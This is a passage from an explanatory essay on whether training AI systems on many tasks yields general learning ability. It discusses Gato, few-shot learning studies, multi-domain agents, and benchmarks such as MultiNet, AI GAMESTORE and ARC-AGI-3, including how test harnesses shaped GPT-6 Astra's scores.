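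The specialist networks show how much performance Gato lost by training on many tasks. As well as the Atari specialist that outplayed Gato, DeepMind trained a network of 79 million parameters on all 50 Meta-World tasks. It succeeded in 96.6% of attempts, without the direct readings from the physics simulator that Gato received. Gato's figure for Meta-World, 87%, is a share of the specialists' scores and not a success rate, so the two are not strictly comparable. Still, a network one-fifteenth the size of Gato nearly mastered the Meta-World tasks when it was trained on nothing else.

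### Whether examples in a prompt teach a task

GPT-3 doesn't need fine-tuning for a new task, so it seems a better candidate for a system that has learned to learn. But Brown and colleagues left open how much the examples in a prompt teach the network a new task and how much they only help it recognise one it already knows.

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2020), in *GPT-3: a disappointing paper*, thought GPT-3 was mostly recognizing tasks it already knew rather than learning new ones from the prompt. In OpenAI's plot for SuperGLUE, the score rises from no examples to one and is then nearly flat, whereas one would expect a system that learns from examples to keep improving. For the arithmetic tests, OpenAI put 50 solved sums in the prompt. The blogger questioned what the fiftieth could clarify that the first 49 had not, since anyone who can add would need fewer examples to see that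 the task is addition.

The recognition account can be written as a formula. Suppose training has left the network with a stock of tasks, and $P(t)$ is how likely task $t$ seems before it sees any examples. After $k$ examples, with questions $x_i$ and answers $y_i$, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(t\mid \text{examples})\;\propto\;P(t)\prod_{i=1}^{k}P(y_i\mid x_i,t)$$

Each example makes the tasks that fit it more probable and the rest less so. If each example rules out half of the remaining tasks, 20 examples are enough to pick one task out of a million. On this account, accuracy should rise quickly and then level off, as it did on SuperGLUE.

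Accuracy did not level off so soon on the puzzle with stray symbols inside words. It kept rising well after the first example, although one example makes the task fairly clear to a human reader. Brown and colleagues' evidence therefore supports different conclusions for different tasks.

nostalgebraist also described what better evidence would look like. If GPT-3 has a general ability to pick up rules, it should cope with "fake arithmetics" in which the plus sign means something else, because the examples then carry information that its training did not. If it has only learned ordinary arithmetic, it should fail. The blogger was more impressed by a small test with invented words. Told that to "farduddle" means to jump up and down really fast, GPT-3 wrote a sensible sentence about a little sister doing "crazy farduddles". OpenAI reported six successes in six attempts and left it there, although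 it had tested some 40 less interesting tasks thoroughly. Six attempts are too few to give a reliable rate, since a system that succeeds only 61% of the time would get all six right about one time in twenty.

Two years later, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tested the recognition account by giving models examples with random labels. In a prompt for sorting film reviews, for instance, each sample review would be labelled "positive" or "negative" at random instead of correctly. Accuracy hardly fell on a range of classification and multiple-choice tasks in 12 models, including GPT-3, though it should have collapsed if the models were learning the tasks from the pairing of texts and labels. It mattered more that the examples showed which labels were possible, what sort of text to expect and how the prompt was laid out.

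This is strong evidence that on such tasks the examples mostly trigger an ability the model already has. It doesn't show that models can't learn from a prompt, because in these tasks a model can guess the rule from the labels alone. When the rule exists only in the examples, as in made-up arithmetic, random answers would remove the only information about it.

In a later review of the post, nostalgebraist stood by most of it and said that calling few-shot prompting "meta-learning", or learning to learn, had caused a lot of confusion. But the blogger withdrew the claim that the paper was about as uninteresting as one could imagine, and admitted not having realised that OpenAI seriously expected people to use prompts in practice. Many commenters had disagreed with the post, especially its view that the few-shot results were unimpressive.

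Nobody can list the tasks in GPT-3's training text, so nobody can say with confidence which test tasks were new to it. *Meta-Learning Transformers to Improve In-Context Generalization* (2025) makes this point about large language models in general, and proposes training a transformer on several small datasets whose contents are known. Earlier researchers had gone further and built the tasks themselves.

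### How many training tasks it takes

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) used tasks simple enough that they could calculate the best possible answer. Each task is a hidden list $w$ of eight random numbers. A question is another list $x$ of eight random numbers, and its answer is $y=w\cdot x+\varepsilon$, where $w\cdot x$ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products, and $\varepsilon$ is random noise with variance $\sigma^2=0.25$. A transformer sees up to 16 questions with their answers that share a hidden list, and predicts each answer from its question and the pairs before it.

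During training, the hidden lists came from a fixed set of $M$ lists. The researchers varied $M$ and kept the total number of training sequences the same. Then they tested the network on new lists drawn at random in the same way.

There are two sensible ways to estimate the hidden list. One is to compare the examples with every list in the stock and take a weighted average:

$$\hat w_{\text{stock}}=\sum_{i=1}^{M}\frac{e^{-S_i/2\sigma^2}}{\sum_{l=1}^{M}e^{-S_l/2\sigma^2}}\;w^{(i)}$$

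$S_i$ is the sum of the squared errors that stored list $w^{(i)}$ would make on the examples so far, so lists that fit well get most of the weight. This is the recognition account in its purest form, and no method does better on the training tasks. The other is ridge regression, a standard statistical method that ignores the stock:

$$\hat w_{\text{ridge}}=(X^{\mathsf T}X+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}X^{\mathsf T}\mathbf{y}$$

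Here the rows of $X$ are the questions so far, $\mathbf{y}$ holds their answers, and $I$ is the identity matrix. No method does better on new tasks.

The stock method and ridge regression give different estimates in a case with one number per list. Suppose the stock contains only 1 and 3, and a new task has a hidden number of 2.6. Ignoring noise in the examples, the question 1 then has the answer 2.6. After one such example, the stock method estimates 2.98, and after ten its estimate is almost exactly 3, the nearest task in the stock. Ridge regression estimates 2.08 after one example, 2.54 after ten and 2.59 after a hundred, so it approaches the correct number even though 2.6 is not in the stock.

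With up to about 64 training tasks, Raventós and colleagues' network behaved like the stock method, doing as well as possible on the tasks it was trained on but badly on new ones. With more training tasks, it began to do much better than the stock method on new tasks, and with enough it nearly matched ridge regression.

The team located a threshold by varying the amount of training for each number of tasks, $M$. More training on the same tasks pushed the network towards the stock method below the threshold and towards ridge regression above it. The threshold lay between $2^{14}$ (16,384) and $2^{15}$ (32,768) tasks for the main network, and at about $2^{11.5}$ (2,900) for a smaller one.

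Above the threshold, the network did slightly worse on its training tasks than the stock method would have. It had found a more general solution instead of the best one for the problem it was trained on. Raventós and colleagues conclude that recognising tasks from training can't fully explain in-context learning. This seems right for their toy problems, and it makes it more plausible that language models also learn from prompts, but it doesn't show how much GPT-3 did so.

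Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, had found a similar change with images. They made new tasks by scrambling MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Each task used one random way of mixing the pixels in all its images and shuffled the labels, so that all the threes might be labeled "seven". The network saw a series of scrambled images with their labels and had to label the next one. When the scrambling was new to it, it could do this only by learning from those examples.

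As the number of training tasks grew, the transformer's behaviour went through three phases:

- With few tasks, it memorised them all. It was right from the first image, and further examples made no difference.
- With more tasks, it used the examples to work out which known task it was facing. Its accuracy improved along the series, but only on tasks from training.
- With at least 8,192 tasks, in a large enough network, it also improved along the series on scramblings it had never seen.

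The learning method that the transformer acquired from scrambled digits also worked to some extent on other kinds of pictures. The table compares the accuracy of a transformer trained only on scrambled digits, after 99 labelled examples of a new task, with that of a network trained from scratch on each task by standard gradient descent, with one update per example. There are ten possible labels, so guessing gives about 10%.

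| Pictures in the new task | Transformer trained on scrambled digits | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 73.7% | 70.3% |
| Clothing | 62.2% | 50.8% |
| Japanese characters | 53.4% | 37.9% |
| Small colour photos | 19.4% | 14.8% |
| House numbers | 14.6% | 10.2% |

The transformer learned faster than gradient descent on every kind of picture, although nobody had programmed a learning method into it. But it did only a little better than guessing on photos and house numbers, so it was a general learner only for fairly simple pictures.

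Training on many tasks was not enough by itself. Kirsch and colleagues also trained a plain network that saw one image at a time. The number of tasks it could handle grew in proportion to its size, but it never coped with a new one, because it had no examples to learn from. Gato's short context window left little room for examples, which may partly explain why it did not learn from prompts. On the real robot, DeepMind cut the context length to 1 so that the arm could react in time. In that setting, Gato could not have learned from a demonstration however it was trained. DeepMind did use prompts to tell Gato which of its known tasks it faced, which matches the middle phase.

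Comparing Gato's 604 tasks with 8,192 doesn't mean much, because the threshold depends on the set-up. In Raventós and colleagues' experiments, it rose with the length of the hidden lists and the size of the network, and fell with stronger weight decay, a training rule that keeps the weights small. The effect of size complicates Gwern's argument that varied problems force a network into real learning. Kirsch and colleagues found that a network needs a certain size to hold a learning method at all. But a bigger network can also memorise more easily, so it may need more variety before it stops memorising.

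In both studies, the training tasks were also thousands of random variations on one kind of task, and most of the new tasks were of the same kind. The studies explain how a network can become able to learn any task of a familiar kind, but not whether training on a few hundred very different tasks has the same effect. The experiments with agents provide more direct evidence on that question.

### Mixed training after Gato

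Most later agents handled a narrower range of tasks than Gato. DeepMind's RoboCat (2023) worked only with robot arms. Open X-Embodiment (2023) pools existing robot datasets from many laboratories. The papers on both reported positive transfer, meaning that robots did better when trained on data from other tasks or robots as well as their own. This supports training on many tasks within robotics, where the tasks have a lot in common, but leaves open whether training on video games helps a robot.

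In *From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents* (2024), Szot, Mazoure and colleagues at Apple and Georgia Tech returned to a training mixture closer to Gato's. To build their Generalist Embodied Agent (GEA), they took a model already trained on web text and images and trained it further on 2.2 million recordings of successful attempts at tasks involving robot arms, household robots, video games, simple grid worlds and Android phone apps. The recordings included part of Open X-Embodiment. They then added reinforcement learning in three of the environments.

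To see whether the mixture helped, they trained a small version on all domains together and compared it with versions trained on one domain each. They reported that the version trained on all domains did better on all five benchmarks. Elsewhere in the paper, they repeated the training on all domains three times with different random seeds to check how much the results vary by chance. The table shows both sets of results. The scores are success rates in percent, except for the video games, where 100 would match an expert.

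| Benchmark | One domain only | All domains, as compared by the team | All domains, mean of three seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CALVIN (robot arm at a table) | 35.5 | 48.0 | 43.8 |
| Procgen (video games) | 23.7 | 24.5 | 27.2 |
| AndroidControl (phone apps) | 48.9 | 50.5 | 49.2 |
| BabyAI (grid world) | 82.1 | 84.7 | 81.7 |
| Habitat Pick (household robot) | 54.5 | 57.0 | 49.5 |

Mixed data clearly helped on CALVIN, where all three seeds scored at least seven points higher than the version trained on CALVIN alone. All three also scored higher on Procgen, but by smaller margins. AndroidControl and BabyAI show no real difference. On Habitat Pick, the reported gain of 2.5 points becomes a loss of five, and all three seeds scored lower than the version trained on that task alone. The single-domain versions had only one run each, and with about 200 test episodes, chance alone can easily move a score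 near 50% by three or four points. These results suggest that breadth helped on one or two of the five benchmarks and may have hurt on one.

Szot and colleagues' tests with pairs of domains fit this. Performance on Procgen and CALVIN improved greatly when they were paired with certain domains, and performance on AndroidControl improved slightly when it was paired with Procgen, which also uses a fixed set of actions. Performance on Habitat Pick and BabyAI fell in several pairings. The team thinks CALVIN performance improved so much because the mixture contained plenty of other data on handling objects, which would mean that related tasks helped here too.

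Pretraining on web text and images helped much more than mixing domains. Without it, the small version scored 0% on CALVIN and 9% on Habitat Pick. Most of the benefit seems to have come from the images. The agent scored 34.5% on Habitat Pick with only the visual part of the pretrained model, and 9.5% with only the language part. Text and images had helped Gato only on the apple-collecting task, which also had fairly natural-looking pictures. Both results suggest that broad training helps an agent more when it can reuse visual skills than when it would have to reuse ways of acting.

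Reinforcement learning on some tasks raised GEA's score on Habitat Pick from 60.5% to 82.5%. The average score on the tasks left out of this training stayed about the same, but the score on one of them, Atari, fell from 40.3 to 32.7.

In their abstract, Szot and colleagues credit GEA with strong generalisation to "unseen tasks", but most of these were familiar kinds of task with new houses, instructions, backgrounds or object positions, and nothing in Atari was new. They also say that GEA can't operate an arbitrary body in an arbitrary environment without further training.

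Hoepner, Kuric and van Hoof (*Making Universal Policies Universal*, 2025) connected the work on agents with the work on thresholds by varying how many kinds of agent the training data included. They used BabyAI, in which an agent moves around a grid to reach an object. Their agents all saw the same grid but had different sets of moves; one couldn't turn left, for example, and another could step diagonally. A shared planner predicted what the grid should look like over the next few steps, and a small separate network for each agent selected the moves to produce those changes.

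Pooling the recordings of six types of agent helped all six on average. In the version with distracting objects, their success rate rose from 63% with each agent's own small dataset to 89% when the planner trained on all the recordings and received a list of each agent's possible moves. But the planner did not generalise to two types of agent it had not seen in training. They reached the right object 54% of the time, compared with 65% with their own small datasets. The planner received a list of their moves too, but it had apparently not learned to use such lists in general.

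The researchers then replaced the recordings from six types with the same number of recordings from 6,595 types, made by combining 18 moves in different ways. Success with unseen types rose from 54% to 91%. When the planner received a short demonstration of the agent's moves instead of a list, success rose from 40% to 61%. Since the amount of data was unchanged, the gains must have come from its variety, as in the experiments with hidden lists and scrambled digits.

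Training on more types of agent was not the only way to reach this level of performance. With the original six types, a planner that looked two steps ahead and left each agent's own controller to find a route reached 92% with unseen agents, because it no longer proposed moves that an agent couldn't make. Each controller had to learn from recordings of its own agent, so this method needs some data from every new agent. Fine-tuning the shared planner on a small dataset from the new agent worked about as well, at 90%.

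The unseen agents in this experiment combined familiar moves in new ways, and they all saw the grid in the same way. Hoepner and colleagues caution that the benefits of pooling may not carry over to data like Open X-Embodiment, where the robots' camera views also differ greatly.

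## How current language models and multi-modal agents do on unfamiliar tasks

In the transfer experiments, most new tasks closely resembled the training tasks. Since 2025, several teams have tested language models and action-trained agents on tasks further from their training. These scores go out of date quickly. On one set of games, the best score rose from 0.50% in March 2026 to 62.7% in September, or to 99.9% with different software around the same model.

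### GPT-5, π0 and Magma on six kinds of task

*Benchmarking the Generality of Vision-Language-Action Models* (Guruprasad, Chowdhury et al., 2025) compares three models trained in very different ways. GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of August 2025, takes text and images and had no special training in controlling robots. π0 ("pi-zero") is a vision-language-action model trained on about 10,000 hours of robot recordings covering 68 tasks. Magma's developers trained it on images, text and actions together so that one model could handle both software and robots.

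The team's benchmark, MultiNet v1.0, combines existing datasets for six kinds of task. The models got instructions but no worked examples or fine-tuning.

| Kind of task | Dataset | GPT-5 | Magma | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday physics | PIQA | Best | In between | Near zero |
| Recognising objects in varied images | ODinW | Best | In between | Near zero |
| Questions about a 3D room, seen from a given position | SQA3D | Best, but weak | In between | Near zero |
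| Calling software functions during a conversation | BFCL | 37.4% | In between | Near zero |
| Cooperating in a kitchen game | Overcooked | Low | Low | Low |
| Predicting robot movements | Open X-Embodiment | Smallest errors | Large errors | Large errors |

The team took GPT-5's score for function calling from that benchmark's public leaderboard and did not run the test itself.

The models failed in different ways. Magma often answered a question with a string of coordinates. Guruprasad and colleagues think this is because it had learned to mark positions on screens and in instructional videos, which some of the test images resemble. GPT-5 usually kept to the required format, but sometimes wrote an explanation where the scoring software required a single number. The two cooks in the kitchen game have 36 possible combinations of moves, and π0 kept choosing the same two whatever was on the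 screen.

π0's failure on language is the most dramatic result. It started out as PaliGemma, a model with 3 billion parameters that takes images and text and produces text. π0's developers disconnected the part that produces text and added one that outputs robot movements. To ask π0 questions at all, Guruprasad and colleagues copied its weights into a fresh copy of PaliGemma that still had its original text output. The combined model mostly repeated the fragment "increa", and over 90% of its answers were invalid.

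Guruprasad and colleagues attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material destroys what a network learned earlier. The result shows that π0's weights no longer work with PaliGemma's text output. It is weaker evidence that the knowledge is gone, since π0 may still hold much of it in a form that the old output can't use. Retraining only the text output for a short time and measuring how fast the answers recover could test this. PaliGemma's developers also meant it to be fine-tuned before use, so the original model might have done badly on some of these questions too. The team calls forgetting a structural consequence of how developers now train such models, but π0 alone is weak evidence for such a broad claim, and Magma could still answer some of the questions after it was trained to act.

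GPT-5 made smaller errors than π0 on Open X-Embodiment, even though π0 had trained on part of that dataset and this was the only familiar test it took. The test used recorded data, not a moving robot. Each model was given a camera image and had to predict the numbers that the robot's controller had recorded next. GPT-5's prompt also included the minimum, maximum and average of many of these numbers. If a number ranges from −0.05 to 0.05 with an average of 0.002, a model that always answers 0.002 is never wrong by more than 0.052. Answering 0.5, which is on the wrong scale, gives an error of at least 0.45. GPT-5 could therefore have kept its errors small without being able to control a robot arm, and its lead over a working robot model suggests that the test measures something other than robot control.

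On the whole, the MultiNet v1.0 results fit the view that a model's breadth reflects its training, because π0 and Magma tended to give the kind of output they had been trained to produce even when the task required another kind. Someone who equates breadth with general capability can answer that GPT-5, the model with the widest training, came first on almost every test, and that many of the other failures were formatting errors. Either way, critics of task lists can object to how the tasks were chosen. MultiNet v1.0 excludes Atari because its graphics are not realistic and another benchmark because many papers already report it, and neither reason has much to do with what general ability consists of.

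### Why the earlier version favoured robot models

Seven months earlier, the same group had reported almost the opposite, that action-trained models generally did better than language models that accept images. *Benchmarking Vision, Language, & Action Models in Procedurally Generated, Open-Ended Action Environments* (Guruprasad, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested models for MultiNet v0.2 on recordings of expert agents playing the 16 Procgen games, simple 2D games whose levels a program generates. At each moment, a model was given the screen and had to predict the expert's next action.

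Its main measure was macro recall. This is calculated by taking the moments when the expert chose a given action, finding the share in which the model predicted that action, and averaging these shares over all available actions. A model that picks actions at random scores one divided by the number of actions. That is 10 or 11% in most of the games, which have nine or ten actions, and somewhat less in games with extra actions such as firing.

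| Model | Training | Usual macro recall |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | Robot actions | 9–12% |
| GPT-4.1 | Text and images | 7–11% |
| π0 Base | Robot actions | 6–10% |
| GPT-4o | Text and images | 2–9% |
| π0-FAST | Robot actions | Often below 6% |
| Random choice among nine or ten actions | None | 10–11% |

OpenVLA, a robot model, came first with roughly the score of a random player, and π0-FAST, another robot model, came last. A large part of the difference comes from software that forces OpenVLA's predictions into the allowed range, so it never gave an invalid action. GPT-4o and π0-FAST had no such step, and in some games over 80% of their answers were invalid. When the team ignored invalid answers and looked at the share of correct predictions, all three robot models scored higher than both GPT models. But that measure favours models that often guess a common action. OpenVLA most often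 predicted "do nothing", which the team suspects is too common in the recordings because it also served as a default label.

The results of the two versions of MultiNet therefore conflict less than their conclusions do. OpenVLA, the winner of the first, was not tested in the second. The first required only actions, while the second mostly required words, which π0 could no longer produce. GPT-5 was also a newer model than GPT-4.1. The 2025 scores were near random, so they are too weak to support any hope they might raise that practice with robots transfers to games. They don't show that transfer is impossible either, because π0 was given blank images in place of its usual extra camera views and zeros in place of joint readings.

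### Newer agents for games and robots

Developers have since released stronger action-trained systems that usually include a large language model. Google DeepMind's SIMA 2, announced in November 2025, uses the company's Gemini model to play 3D video games from the image on the screen. DeepMind reported that it could carry out instructions in games left out of its training, including the Viking survival game *ASKA*. This is better evidence of transfer than a score on training games. But 3D games share many conventions, such as how a player moves, collects things and opens menus, so a sceptic can treat a new game, like Gato's held-out levels, as a variation on familiar tasks.

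In the most recent robotics result, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on live Mercedes-Benz production lines in late 2026 with a 96% success rate, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. That is much higher than Gato's 50% at stacking blocks, and the setting was a working factory. But sorting parts is a single job, so the result is better evidence of reliability than of breadth. If the rate applies to each part, the robot would still mishandle about 40 parts in every thousand.

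### Games that people made for people

In *AI GAMESTORE*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) propose measuring breadth with the games that people invent for one another, weighting each game by how likely people are to create and spread it. They argue that people design games as small versions of real activities, such as planning, moving through space and dealing with others, so the games together cover most human skills. The proposal has the same form as Legg and Hutter's measure, but it gives almost no weight to computable environments that nobody would want to play.

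The researchers could not use commercial games directly because the games are copyrighted and run on different software. They collected 7,500 entries from Apple's App Store charts in 15 countries, plus 500 independent games from the online shop Steam. They kept popular, highly rated games and had a language model judge which ones would suit the test. Another language model then wrote simplified versions of 100 of them, and members of the team played each version and asked for corrections until it worked. This took about half an hour per game, so the team can keep adding games as old ones become too easy or leak into training data.

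In the test, 106 people each played ten of the games for 120 seconds per game. Seven models also got 120 seconds of game time. Because the models respond slowly, the game paused after every second while the model chose its next actions and updated a page of notes that served as its memory. Counting these pauses, the models took at least 12 times as long as the people.

To combine the games, the team set the median human score in each one to 100 and took a geometric mean:

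$$\text{score}=\left(\prod_{g=1}^{100}s_g\right)^{1/100}\qquad s_g=100\times\frac{\text{model's points in game } g}{\text{median human points in game } g}$$

Any $s_g$ below 1 counts as 1, and any above 10,000 counts as 10,000. The best model scored 8.5. GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 all scored below 10, and the differences among the top six models were not statistically significant.

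The best model's score of 8.5 is a geometric mean, which complete failures lower sharply, so it doesn't show that the model typically earned 8.5% of a person's points. The models got almost nowhere in 30 to 40% of the games, scored between 10 and 30% of the human median in most of the others, and beat it in a few easy ones. A model that equalled the median person in 65 games and scored nothing in the other 35 would get 20, while an ordinary average would give about 65. Ying and colleagues' choice makes sense if a general system must have some ability at every task, but it makes the gap between models and people look larger than an ordinary average would.

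The models did worst in games that depend heavily on memory, planning or working out how the game world behaves. They did about as badly in slow-paced puzzle and strategy games as in the whole set, so slow reactions are not the main reason for their low scores. Scores were also lower in games that required more kinds of ability at once.

These results are evidence against the view that models with high scores on text benchmarks in early 2026 had human-like generality. Defenders of the models can argue that their weakness on memory may partly come from the test set-up, because the models had only recent screenshots and their own notes, while a person remembers what happened a minute ago without effort. Chollet's followers object that adults bring years of experience with games to the test, so giving people and models equal time in a game doesn't give them equal experience. The 100 games in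 the test also don't cover the full range of human games. The team excluded games that take longer than a few minutes, need specialist knowledge (poker, for example) or can't run with keyboard controls. Most of the 100 are casual games, and the team presents them as a first step.

The tested models are also several generations old, so none of these scores applies to the systems of late 2026. The ARC games show how much can change in that time.

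### What an agent has to do in ARC-AGI-3

Chollet's ARC puzzles have gone through three versions. In the first two, the solver sees a few examples of one coloured grid turning into another and must work out the result for a new case. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that the best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24.03% on the second version, ARC-AGI-2. The winning entry of 2026 reached 91.25%, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026).

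ARC-AGI-3 replaces puzzles with small turn-based games that come with no instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the series, explains in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that an agent must experiment to learn what its actions do, what the goal is and how to reach it. The games contain no language and should need only the innate kinds of knowledge on Chollet's list. In one game, the player moves through a maze with guards and patrols. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes a preview version with six games of eight to ten levels each, in which every new level added to the rules.

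An agent's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. The foundation had about 500 members of the public play the games, without selecting them for skill at puzzles. The penalty for extra actions is quadratic (*Explore Before You Solve*, 2026), so an agent that needs twice as many actions as the human baseline gets a quarter of the credit, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. This makes it hard to score well by trying every possible move. It also means that an agent could in principle solve every game and still score 1%, if it took ten times as many actions as the baseline.

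The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the environments means that people can finish every game, not that an average person would score 100%. OpenAI estimated from the published gameplay records that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

When the foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50%. This strongly favoured Chollet's side, since the same models did very well on exams and programming tests. But in *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the organisers had described every version of ARC as designed to be "easy for humans, hard for AI". A test built around the weaknesses of current models can't show how those models would do on unfamiliar tasks in general, even if it confirms that the weaknesses exist.

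By July, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.16%. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for OpenAI's new model, 62.7% and 99.9%, on games that ARC Prize does not publish.

### Why GPT-6 Astra has two scores

The two scores come from different harnesses. A harness is the software around a model in a test. Here it sends the model the state of the game, carries out the model's actions and determines what stays in the model's context from earlier turns.

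ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every company's models. It lets a model carry notes forward, and the model has to select what to write in them. With the Provider Adapter harness, a model can use memory features that its developer built. For Astra, this meant its private reasoning stayed available from one action to the next, in a form ARC Prize can't read. The software also condensed the history when it got too long, a step called compaction.

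OpenAI had campaigned for such a change in July, after its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders wrote that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but had to work out the game again each turn. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. Keeping the reasoning and turning on compaction raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it produced a sixth as much text. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but the experiment was simple, and ARC Prize's own later runs with Astra were consistent with its result.

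ARC Prize ran Astra at six settings of reasoning effort, which control how much the model writes to itself before it acts. The table shows each run's score and its total cost to the nearest thousand dollars.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
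| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

With the adapter, reasoning effort hardly affects Astra's score. It scored 96.7% with no reasoning, 34 points more than at maximum effort on the Standard harness, as TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out. This is a little surprising if retained reasoning explains the gain, since a run without reasoning should have little to retain. Better handling of the game's history may therefore account for much of the gain. It is also unclear why low effort did worse than no reasoning on the Standard harness. Perhaps Astra wrote more of its thinking into its visible notes when it couldn't reason privately, and those notes were kept.

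Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but those scores came from different harnesses. TNW admits that its launch coverage made the same comparison. On the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large gain.

Both of Astra's scores depend on the test setup as well as the network, and which one describes Astra better depends on the purpose. The Standard harness allows a fairer comparison between companies, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The adapter is closer to how people use the model, and arguably to how the human testers played, since they could remember their thinking from one move to the next.

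### Why ARC Prize does not call the result AGI

OpenAI claims in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize agrees that the result is a major milestone. With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. Before the release, the organisers expected models to keep needing many more actions than people even after they learned to finish the games. They now say this holds only for brute-force methods. Once a leading model has worked out the rules of a game, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person.

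Astra's notes give some idea of how it did this. It invented a shorthand for each game to record where things were, the rules it had inferred and the moves it planned. In a separate trial with a harness called PRO-LONG, where it could also run code, it wrote small programs for the maze game that found routes, handled combat and predicted the patrols. ARC Prize treats that trial as a test of the model together with its tools, because the human players had no tools.

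ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It withholds the label from Astra because ARC-AGI-3 tests only a small part of that ability. Every game has fixed rules, a definite goal and no element of chance, while real work often has unclear goals and surroundings that change for reasons nobody controls. ARC Prize had already said at the launch, when models scored below 1%, that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so it did not adopt this position in response to Astra.

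The result is still the best evidence so far for the view that broad training can produce a general ability to learn. Astra had to discover the rules for itself, and it did so in fewer actions than most people needed. This is much harder to explain as switching between stored skills than anything Gato did. The result also counters the claim that language models can only do what resembles their training text, at least for worlds as small and orderly as these.

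People who accept Chollet's definition can still disagree about how well Astra learns. The number of actions measures a system's experience within a game, but not the knowledge or training it had beforehand. Astra had vast amounts of training, and developers can practise on 25 public games and make as many similar ones as they like. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI did so. If it did, Astra may be very good at learning small grid games without being equally good at learning other things.

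The competition results also suggest that a system doesn't have to be general to do well on ARC-AGI-3. In the 2025 preview, the best AI entry was an image-processing network trained by reinforcement learning, which scored 12.58%. Faisal reports that by December 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% with a provider adapter, while the team Tufa Labs had won the competition with 72.56%. Winning entries have to run offline, so they can't use a large commercial model over the internet. Tufa Labs built its entry for this contest and was tested under different conditions from Astra, so the two scores are not directly comparable. But if a purpose-built program can solve most of these games, a high score on them isn't enough to show that Astra is general.

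## Whether many benchmark scores reflect one underlying ability

A program built only for the ARC games may be useless at everything else. Language models look different, because a model that beats its rivals at school maths usually beats them at programming and science questions too. Psychologists noticed the same pattern in people more than a century ago and used it to define general intelligence. On this view from psychometrics, the science of mental measurement, generality depends much more on how scores on different tasks rise and fall together than on the number of tasks. If scores on 600 tasks were unrelated, they would be evidence of 600 separate skills, but if they all moved together, a handful of tasks would give us nearly as much information as the full set.

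### From correlations to a general factor

A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. It is 1 if they rise together perfectly, around 0 if they are unrelated, and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman reported that scores on very different mental tests were all positively correlated, a pattern researchers now call the positive manifold. He suggested that a single general ability, *g*, explained these correlations.

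Principal component analysis shows how strong such a pattern is. Suppose many models take two tests, and we plot each model as a point, with one score on the horizontal axis and the other on the vertical axis. If models that score higher on one test also tend to score higher on the other, the points form a long, thin cloud. The first principal component is the direction along the length of the cloud, and the second runs across its width. The same method works with more tests, which add more directions.

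To compare components, researchers rescale every test so that its scores have a variance (the average squared distance from the mean) of 1. The total variance of $K$ tests is then $K$, and the components divide it between them. The amount that goes to each one is its eigenvalue, written $\lambda$. If two tests have a correlation of 0.8, the eigenvalues are 1.8 and 0.2, so the first component has 90% of the variance. If $K$ tests all have the same positive correlation $r$ with one another, the first component's share is

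$$\frac{1+(K-1)r}{K}$$

If every pair of ten tests has a correlation of 0.6, the first principal component explains 64% of the variance in scores. On tests of people, the figure is typically 40 to 60%, as Krakauer notes in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026).

Factor analysis is closely related to this method. It treats part of each test's variance as error or as specific to that test, and is used to estimate hidden factors that explain the variance the tests share. A general factor is one that every test depends on. To apply either method to AI, researchers substitute models for people and benchmarks for mental tests.

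### What the studies of language models found

In the first such study, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Burnell and colleagues analysed 29 models on tasks from HELM and found three factors, which they named comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. The factors were positively correlated, so finding three of them does not rule out a single underlying ability. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) reports that comprehension, the largest factor, had a correlation of 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with language modelling. The three-factor solution, based on only 29 language models, also fitted the data poorly by the usual standards.

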